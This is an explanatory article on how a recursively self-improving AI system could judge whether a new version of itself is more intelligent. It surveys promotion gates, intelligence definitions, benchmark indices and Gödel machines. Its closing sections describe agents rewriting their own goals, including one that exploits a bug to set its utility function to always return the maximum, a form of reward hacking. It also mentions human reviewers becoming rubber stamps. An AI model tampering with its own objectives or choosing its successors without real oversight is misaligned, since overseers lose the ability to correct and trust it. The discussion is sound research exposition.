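# How an AI system could judge whether a new version of itself is more intelligent

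## Deciding whether to adopt a new version

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself or builds a successor, and the new version then does the same. This requires both a source of new versions and a way to decide which to keep, because software can rewrite itself without getting better. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the idea, gives the example of some computer viruses, which alter their own code only to hide from detection programs.

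### The improvement loop

One round of the process has four steps:

1. A *proposer* makes a *candidate*, a possible new version of the system. The proposer is often the *incumbent*, the version now in use. It may retrain the model at the system's core, or leave the model alone and rewrite the *harness*: the code around the model, including its prompts, tools and memory.
2. A test compares the candidate with the incumbent.
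3. A *gate*, the procedure that accepts or rejects candidates, applies a rule to the test results.
4. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent and makes the next proposal. After a rejection the incumbent stays in use and the proposer tries again.

The *criterion* is the property used to judge whether a candidate is better. Suppose the system repairs faulty computer programs, and the criterion is how many faults it can repair. Its *true score* is then the share it would repair of all the faults users will ever bring to it. Nobody can compute that number, so the gate uses a *measured score*, such as the share of 200 sample faults that the system repairs. The two scores can differ because the sample is small, because it only loosely resembles the users' faults, or because the proposer had access to it and made a candidate that fits it. *Held-out tasks*, which played no part in producing the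 candidate, guard against only the last of these problems.

A gate makes a *false promotion* when it accepts a candidate whose true score is no higher than the incumbent's. A *sound* gate never does this, and a *complete* gate never rejects a real improvement. A gate can trivially be sound by rejecting every candidate, or complete by accepting every one. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is meant to be sound. It accepts a change only after proving that the change will raise expected reward. Practical systems rely on tests, and they make some false promotions and reject some real improvements.

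A more formal version of the loop appears in Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of systems built on large pretrained models. In slightly simplified notation, a round of self-improvement is

$$A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t}, E_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the system at round $t$, meaning the model's weights together with its harness. $E_t$ is whatever the system learns from running itself on some tasks, such as rewards, critiques or proposed edits, and $U$ is the rule that turns this signal into a lasting change. The equation has no separate symbol for the gate, so any gate is part of $U$, and the definition allows a $U$ that commits every proposed change. Because $U$ takes the whole history of versions as input, it can also restore an old one. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s did this by letting a system modify itself first and then undoing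 the modifications that had not led to faster reward.

Mistakenly adopting a version that is no better does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in an ordinary software release, because that version makes the next proposals and may also run the next test. Yampolskiy worries that small faults that don't hurt performance, and are therefore hard to detect, can accumulate over generations until the system misjudges its own successors.

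### A game with a winner

The clearest example of the gate is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned only from games against itself. Every 1,000 training steps, the training process saved a snapshot of the neural network as a candidate to replace the best network so far. The candidate played 400 games against that network, with both sides simulating 1,600 lines of play before each move. If the candidate won more than 55 per cent of the games (at least 221), it became the new best network. It then played the games that supplied the training data, and later candidates had to beat it.

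The margin above 50 per cent was meant to prevent promotions by luck. If the 400 games behave like independent coin tosses, a candidate exactly as strong as the incumbent wins 221 or more about 2 per cent of the time. But the margin also rejects most candidates that are only slightly stronger. One that would win 52 per cent of games in the long run passes only about one time in ten. This did little harm to AlphaGo Zero, because training continued from the latest network whether or not that network had passed. A rejection only meant that the older network kept producing the training games for a while.

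This gate is simple because the criterion existed before the program. The rules of Go determine who has won, a computer can apply them, and the test is the same activity the program is supposed to get better at. Even so, the measured score is a little narrower than "plays Go better", because it covers one opponent and one amount of thinking per move. A candidate might have found a weakness peculiar to the incumbent, or its lead might depend on the time allowed. Time has mattered in this way in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that its program gained more from extra thinking time than the best conventional chess and shogi programs did, so the gap between two players depended on how long they had to think.

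That program was AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and it had no gate. Silver and colleagues kept a single network, updated it continually and used the latest version to play the next training games. They ran rating games only to track its progress, not to decide whether to adopt a version. The fully trained AlphaZero beat an AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40. This shows that a loop can reach a very high level without a gate, but not that the gate in AlphaGo Zero was useless, because the two programs also differed in other ways. For example, AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board. Wins and losses still steered AlphaZero's training, because each update moved the network towards better predictions of the final result, and a bad update would tend to show up in later games.

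Chess also raised the question of how much a draw is worth, which Go had not. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. A gate that required wins in more than 55 per cent of games would have rejected it. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64 per cent and passes. Even a game with fixed rules therefore requires a small decision about weights, although hardly anyone would dispute that AlphaZero played better.

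### Two candidates and three rules

Most of the difficulty in deciding whether a new version is "more intelligent" lies in weighing changes in different abilities. For example, the current version might score 60 out of 100 on a test of mathematics and 60 on a test of practical work, such as repairing software or planning a delivery route. The proposer has made two candidates. Candidate A is far better at mathematics but somewhat worse at practical work. Candidate B is slightly better at mathematics and considerably better at practical work.

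| | Mathematics | Practical work | Average, equal weights | Average, one-third weight on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Candidate A | 80 | 55 | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| Candidate B | 62 | 70 | 66 | 67.3 |

With equal weights, A leads B by 67.5 to 66. With a one-third weight on mathematics, B leads by 67.3 to 63.3. If no score may fall, only B qualifies, because A's practical score dropped from 60 to 55. All three rules are reasonable and use the same measurements. More testing would make the four candidate scores more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

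If $w$ is the weight on mathematics, A scores $55 + 25w$ and B scores $70 - 8w$. The two scores are equal at $w = 5/11$, or about 0.45. A scores higher above that weight, and B scores higher below it. A does not beat the incumbent when $w$ is below 0.2, but B beats it at every weight. The choice of weight therefore affects only whether B is better than A, not whether B is an improvement on the incumbent.

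Weighting the tests equally is still a choice, because the result depends on how hard each test is. Suppose the examiners replace the mathematics test with a harder one on which every score is half what it was: 30 for the incumbent, 40 for A and 31 for B. The equal-weight averages are now 47.5 for A and 50.5 for B, so B wins, although neither the candidates nor the stated weights have changed. The harder test halved the differences between the mathematics scores, which had the same effect as giving mathematics less weight.

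The rule against any fall needs no weights, but its result depends heavily on what is on the list. B's 70 for practical work is an average over many kinds of task. If the examiners reported software repair and route planning separately, B might score lower than the current version on one of them, and the rule would then reject B as well. A longer list gives each candidate more chances to fail, if only through bad luck on one test. A strict version of the rule can therefore stop the loop even while good candidates keep arriving.

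### Where the problem comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the self-improvement loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

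Good's definition needs no weights, because a machine that is better than people at everything is better under any weighting. This reasoning works for the first comparison, between the machine and its human designers, but not for the next one, in which the machine has to choose among possible successors that may each be better than it at some things and worse at others. Good declined to speculate about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

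Yampolskiy addressed this gap fifty years later. He observed that a program with one job improves when it makes fewer errors, or gets the same results with less time and memory. With general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the updated version is an improvement at all. He called this obstacle the "multidimensionality of optimization" and illustrated it with two programs, one better at chess and the other at poker. He also noted that a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, a problem he considered unsolved.

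Yampolskiy's statement at one point that "No change is strictly an improvement" seems too strong, and an example in the same survey counts against it. Taken literally, it would mean that a gate that rejects any fall in performance on any possible task could never accept a change. But a program that speeds up other programs can process its own source code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, it might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, then stop gaining after a few more. If the output stays the same and arrives sooner, nothing has been lost. The weaker claim, that a gain in one place often comes with a loss in another, is enough to create the problem in the table. Yampolskiy suggests approximating intelligence with IQ tests made for machines. Such a test would give the gate a single number, but whoever writes it has to decide which tasks to include and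 how much each one counts.

Later writing on self-improving AI calls this difficulty the "intelligence-measuring problem" and adds a complication missing from the two-candidate example, which is that systems with the same average score can fail in different ways. One system may solve every task of moderate difficulty, while another solves much harder tasks but fails badly on one in ten. The first is the better choice for driving a car, but a research group might well prefer the second because the group can discard the failures and keep the discoveries.

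### Who decides in late 2026

For most of the field's history, people have decided whether to adopt a new version. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 critique by Schmidhuber, attribute much of its success to its user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

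Self-modifying systems are now common, though people still make most of the important decisions about them. Ren and colleagues divide the current ones into systems that retrain their own model on experience they have generated and systems that edit their harness, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The large developers also use their models to build the next ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a commentary by an OpenAI employee. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", where the criterion is easiest to apply, and Salvaggio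 points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. None of this amounts to a model choosing its own successor. Around the turn of the year, Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* still described systems that relied on humans to "decide which changes count as genuine progress". It is less clear how much of a check this is in practice. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can turn into "rubber stamps" when they have no time to check what the agents have done.

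## Definitions of intelligence that could rank any two systems

A definition of intelligence that ranked every pair of systems would settle whether candidate A or candidate B was the better successor. It would set the weights for mathematics and practical work, so the gate would only have to measure each system accurately. Researchers have proposed several such definitions. Some are formulas, and others derive a ranking from the results of many existing tests.

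### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known formula. They compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

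An agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
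- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

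Under this definition the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward in the past scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

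Speed does not affect a system's score under Legg and Hutter's definition, because the environment waits for each action. Yampolskiy's program that rewrites itself to run faster, with the same output, would get the same score as before, so a gate that used only this definition would record no improvement. Legg and Hutter defend this choice with the example of a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody, they argue, would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

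Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding the shortest program for something means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this limitation because they set out to define intelligence and left building a test for later.

### Sampling environments at random

Four years later, Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It generates programs from random bits, treats each one as an environment, and averages the reward the agent earns. A particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so short programs appear more often. The sampling therefore applies the weighting without computing $K$. To deal with programs that never finish, Legg and Veness discard any that needs more than 1,000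 steps of computation in a turn.

They wrote the environments in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored lowest, at zero, followed by one that tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method, Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. Whoever runs the test therefore has to decide how long an agent gets to learn.

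Legg and Veness also offer advice for deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent, which applies to almost any gate. The incumbent and the candidate should face the same sample of environments, so that neither benefits from an easier draw. The variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon' - \hat\Upsilon) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon') + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\Upsilon', \hat\Upsilon)$$

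Suppose each version's estimate has a variance of 1. If the versions are tested on separate samples of environments, the covariance is zero and the difference between the estimates has a variance of 2. If they are tested on the same sample and the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, that variance falls to 0.2, so the gate needs a tenth as many environments for the same precision. A correlation that high is plausible when one version is a small modification of the other.

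### How the programming language changes the ranking

The definition still leaves the choice of reference machine open. Suppose agent X earns a total reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, agent Y does the reverse, and they do equally well everywhere else. On one machine, the shortest program for environment 1 is 3 bits long and the shortest for environment 2 is 5 bits long. A second machine swaps these lengths, which reverses the ranking of X and Y.

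| | Complexity of environment 1 | Complexity of environment 2 | X earns | Y earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 | 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Second machine | 5 | 3 | 1/32 | 1/8 |

X is more intelligent on the first machine and Y on the second, although neither agent has changed.

A well-known theorem limits how much the reference machine can affect complexity. A program written for one machine also runs on another once a translator is added, so the complexities differ by at most the length of the translator. A difference of a few bits hardly matters for a long file, but in the formula a difference of two bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of four, which is enough to reverse the order of X and Y.

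Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The construction uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent being scored acts exactly as the favoured agent would, and gives no further reward after the first departure. If this environment has a very short program on the reference machine, it gets most of the weight, so almost any departure ruins the agent's score.

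The same method can give AIXI a low score. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that starts with that action and gives the full reward to an agent that starts with any other. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

These machines are contrived, and a natural choice of universal machine might rule them out. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one by comparing how easily universal machines simulate one another. The calculation required a stable distribution over machines, and none exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with a short translator to some accepted machine, but then someone has to choose the accepted machine.

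The experimental evidence is more encouraging, though limited. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on BF's tape from 2 to 20 and swapped the order of reward and observation, and the results were qualitatively the same. But they tested only variants of one language, on agents that differed greatly in ability. A new version of a system is usually close in ability to the old one, so small changes in the weights given to the environments can reverse their ranking.

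Legg and Veness also point out that a language built around lists would favour agents good at list-like problems, while one built around logical rules would favour agents good at logic. Choosing the machine therefore means choosing how much weight each kind of problem gets. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence has to do with making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity itself as a basis for the definition.

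### No free lunch

Giving every problem the same weight also fails to distinguish better systems from worse ones. The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weights. For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and predicts the third. Whatever rule it uses, it is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences. A rule that continues patterns does no better than one that breaks them, so no new version could be an improvement under equal weighting.

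Bruce Edmonds used this result to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution, which their definition does not use. Real environments are not uniformly distributed either. Software faults, for example, tend to follow a few familiar patterns, so a program that learns those patterns will repair more faults.

This answers Edmonds, but the ranking then depends on which environments are common, which mathematics alone cannot determine. Legg and Veness suggest a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge appears about as often as it does in reality. They consider it much harder to build than their BF test. Using such a machine would also replace a definition of intelligence in general with an estimate of how useful a system is in the real world.

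### Comparisons that need no weights

The rule against any fall in a score needs no weights. In its general form, the rule requires the candidate to *dominate* the incumbent, which means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It can't rank agents X and Y, because each succeeds where the other fails.

If the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. To prove this, Leike and Hutter find the first point at which two agents act differently. They construct one environment that leads up to that point and then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and none for the second's. Another environment does the opposite, so each agent outscores the other in one of the two. This result is a formal counterpart of Yampolskiy's remark that no change is strictly an improvement. It holds because the list includes environments designed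 to penalize one particular choice, so one agent could dominate another on a shorter list of realistic tasks.

Another approach lets the systems judge each other. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), a blog post from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, generalises the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. Agent B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or agent A pretending to be B, and must say which it is. If B is right with probability at most $1/2 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. If B also fails to pass as A, A counts as strictly more intelligent. The idea is that a system that can imitate another perfectly can do everything the other can.

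Such a ranking is useful only if it is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C. The definition does not guarantee this, because B judges A but C judges B, and C might notice something about A that B would miss. Mitropolsky proves transitivity only for a modified test, in which the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself, and for a special class of agents. These agents must sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and must respond to such a request in the same way whatever came before it. Without transitivity, a self-improvement loop could replace version 1 with version 2, and version 2 with version 3, even though version 3 is not at least as intelligent as version 1. Majority voting over several tests can also fail to be transitive, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

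The definition does not guarantee that any two agents are comparable, although Mitropolsky states that they are. An agent that speaks only French and one that speaks only German would each detect the other at once, so neither would count as at least as intelligent as the other. Conversely, a judge that can only guess is right half the time against any partner, so every system would count as at least as intelligent as that judge. Mitropolsky acknowledges that the proof assumes basically competent agents, and says that experiments with current models are under way.

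### Learning a skill quickly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two versions both learn to solve 80 per cent of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one after ten practice puzzles and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill itself because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may be weak evidence that the system can deal with something new.

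Chollet's formula gives more credit for tasks that require more generalisation, and less when the system starts with more built-in knowledge or needs more experience. This is a reason to distrust a new version whose scores rose because its training included more examples of the test. But the formula still averages over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much somebody values each one.

Experience is also hard to count in a self-improving system. A language model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles without anyone knowing. A successor may start from the incumbent's weights or learn from text the incumbent wrote, and the formula does not specify how much of the incumbent's experience to count as the successor's. A practical objection is that a slow learner that ends up more accurate may be the better choice if the work ahead is a familiar task with plenty of examples.

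### A general factor

Psychologists derive weights for different tests from data. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to general intelligence, or $g$. Researchers have applied the same idea to AI by making a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They then look for one number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. If scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, this number accounts for most of the variation.

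Current language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on 10 benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. It compares this with 66 per cent in an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, and with the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists usually attribute to the general factor, $g$, in people. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as between those in the same category (0.79).

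Other studies have found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one that found three: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. The largest accounted for only 33 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks shared. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few aspects of intelligence.

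The single factor leaves out specialised abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge correlate at only 0.04, although some of the correlations in the paper are based on very few models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that one factor explains scores on broad collections of tasks almost completely, but is worst at explaining scores on tests of multi-step reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. A candidate could therefore improve substantially at one of these without its general factor score changing much.

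The percentages are also a problem for a gate because they describe differences across a whole sample, which may include both very weak and very strong models. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up. Suppose general ability accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in a large sample and abilities specific to each test account for the rest. In a group of similar models whose general ability varies only a third as widely, the variance from general ability falls to a ninth of what it was, and its share of the total falls to 25 per cent. An incumbent and its immediate successor are often even closer, so most of the difference between them could lie outside the general factor.

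### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI says combines 41 benchmarks, uses the idea of a single capability. The index addresses a practical problem for a long self-improvement loop. Once a system scores nearly 100 per cent on a benchmark, that benchmark cannot show whether the system's successor is better, and a replacement benchmark has no results for the older versions.

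Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, GPT-5, with an estimated capability of 2.65, would score about 79 per cent. The original GPT-4, at 1.60, would score about 31 per cent.

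Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Not every model has to take every test, because results from models that took both an old test and a new one link the two. The units are arbitrary. The published index fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities.

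The fit is good, but some models still specialise. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81 per cent of the variance on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a borderline second factor with the same pattern, which combines strength at tasks that require a series of actions with weakness in vision and mathematics. Candidates A and B differ in a similar way, which a single index would hide.

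The index also weights tests in ways that nobody chose directly. In Ho and colleagues' fitting method, a test has the most influence on a model's estimated capability when the model scores around 50 per cent, where the curve is steepest. If two tests have the same slope parameter and the model scores 50 per cent on one and 95 per cent on the other, a one-point change on the first has about five times the effect. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and gains in mathematics may not carry over to other work.

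The estimates are probably least reliable near the frontier, where they would matter most for a gate. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues expect their method to overestimate how hard those benchmarks are. A developer can add its own tests to provide more data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes, describes an internal Anthropic version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, but the link between the internal and public scores is sparse.

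Even a correct ranking would not show how much better one system is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, so a one-point gain may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. This is a problem for a gate that requires a minimum gain, or that compares the gain with the cost of running a larger model, but not for one that accepts any higher score.

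### Intelligence as compression

A different kind of test is also based on the shortest program. Finding a short description of some data means finding its pattern, and a system that knows the pattern can predict what comes next. A good predictor can also compress data, by using fewer bits for the symbols it considers more likely. A symbol to which it gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one to which it gave a probability of 1/8 takes three.

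José Hernández-Orallo used this idea to set the questions in his C-Test in the 1990s. One question asks for the next letter in a, d, g, j (the answer is m). A harder one gives a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g, because two sequences alternate). Each question has one explanation clearly shorter than the rest, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes SuperARC, a recent test by a team under Hector Zenil. The team asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other developers to predict and generate short sequences, and to work back from data to the process that produced it. The models mostly gave trivial solutions that printed the data they had been given. Some newer versions scored lower than their predecessors.

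A gate that used SuperARC would have rejected those newer versions, even though Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Zenil's team thinks its results suggest that developers are optimising for tests designed around people, but they would look the same if SuperARC measured a narrow skill that developers had no reason to improve.

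Older criticism of compression tests supports the second reading. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They pointed out that a young child knows a great deal about dealing with the world, but almost none of it would help compress an encyclopaedia. They also criticised the C-Test because the system only observes a sequence and never has to act. Short-sequence prediction has the same limitation.

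Everyone quoted in the King's College London announcement welcomes the work, including Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models. Zenil's team favours combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, so it has a stake in the finding that language models fail. The models it tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might do better. To justify SuperARC as a criterion for accepting new versions, someone would have to show that systems with higher scores also do better at tasks outside the test, and the announcement includes no such comparison.

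## Accepting a new version only on proof

Tests give evidence only about the tasks they include, whereas a proof could cover every task the system will ever meet, as long as someone can specify exactly what the system is, how the world behaves and what counts as success. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design that requires such a proof. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

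### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can use any existing learning method. A proof searcher looks for proofs about the whole system, itself included. These proofs start from axioms that the designer writes in a formal language and stores in the machine. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
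- **Reward:** which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what computation and physical actions cost.
- **Environment:** how the world may respond to the machine's outputs.
- **Mathematics:** the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols.
- **Initial state:** what the memory contains at the start, including the code of both programs.
- **Utility:** the quantity that the machine should maximise.

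The usual choice of utility is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's present state, including its software, and $Env$ is the state of the environment. The reward at time $\tau$ is $r(\tau)$, the present time is $t$, and the machine's life ends at $T$. The expectation $E_\mu$ depends on how likely the environment is to respond in each possible way.

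The machine finds and makes a rewrite in four steps:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs line by line. They can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what part of the memory currently contains. This keeps invalid steps out of the proof.
2. A proof technique also writes a candidate, in the form of a program that would carry out the rewrite.
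3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is the *target theorem* for that candidate: $u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$.
4. If it is, and time $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of continuing to search, not of staying the same forever, because a machine that does not switch now may find a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine can expect a total reward of 100 if it never changes, and 120 if it makes the rewrite it has just found. If it can expect 130 by searching for longer, the theorem is false, and the machine cannot prove it if its axioms are true. If it can expect only 118 by searching for longer, the theorem is true, and the machine switches once it has a proof.

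Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal" in the sense that switching to it now is better than waiting for anything the present searcher might find later. The new software need not be the best possible program, because there may be a better one that the searcher would never find or could never prove better.

The machine therefore has to prove something about the future results of its own search. This is sometimes easy, despite how hard it sounds, because the proof only has to establish which option is better, not by how much. Schmidhuber gives the example of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth making, whatever the exact utilities are. Such a speed-up does not raise the machine's score on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, but it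 does raise the machine's utility if the utility function penalizes computing time.

### The utility function as the criterion

A Gödel machine accepts any new version that it proves will raise expected utility. The target theorem is about utility rather than intelligence, and greater ability is only one way to raise utility. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and so maximise reward by "becoming dumb". The acceptance test would be working correctly, but hardly anyone would call the new version more intelligent.

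Requiring a proof also leaves open the choice between candidate A, which is much better at mathematics, and candidate B, which is much better at practical work. A proof can remove the uncertainty in measuring them, but the designer still has to choose how to weight the two abilities, this time when writing the utility function.

A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. Suppose a software-repair system has an axiom that next year's faults will resemble last year's. It might correctly prove from this that a candidate will repair more faults, but the candidate could then repair fewer because users have moved to another programming language. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms describe a set of possible environments. A larger set is more likely to include the real one, but it makes a rewrite's value harder to prove, because a rewrite that helps in some environments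 may do harm in others.

### Rewriting the goal

The utility function is part of the software, so a rewrite can replace it. Schmidhuber argues that a machine still can't raise its score just by adopting a function that gives everything the maximum value, because it must first prove the replacement useful according to its present utility function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this protection works. At each step in the paper's model, an agent chooses an ordinary action and the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or utility function that it will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time, so it has more freedom than a real system would.

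One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the program that reads the moves lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 a move while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and each move counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. The value of the replacement depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

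| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value if it keeps its utility function | Value if it replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its behaviour will not change | 5 | 5 |
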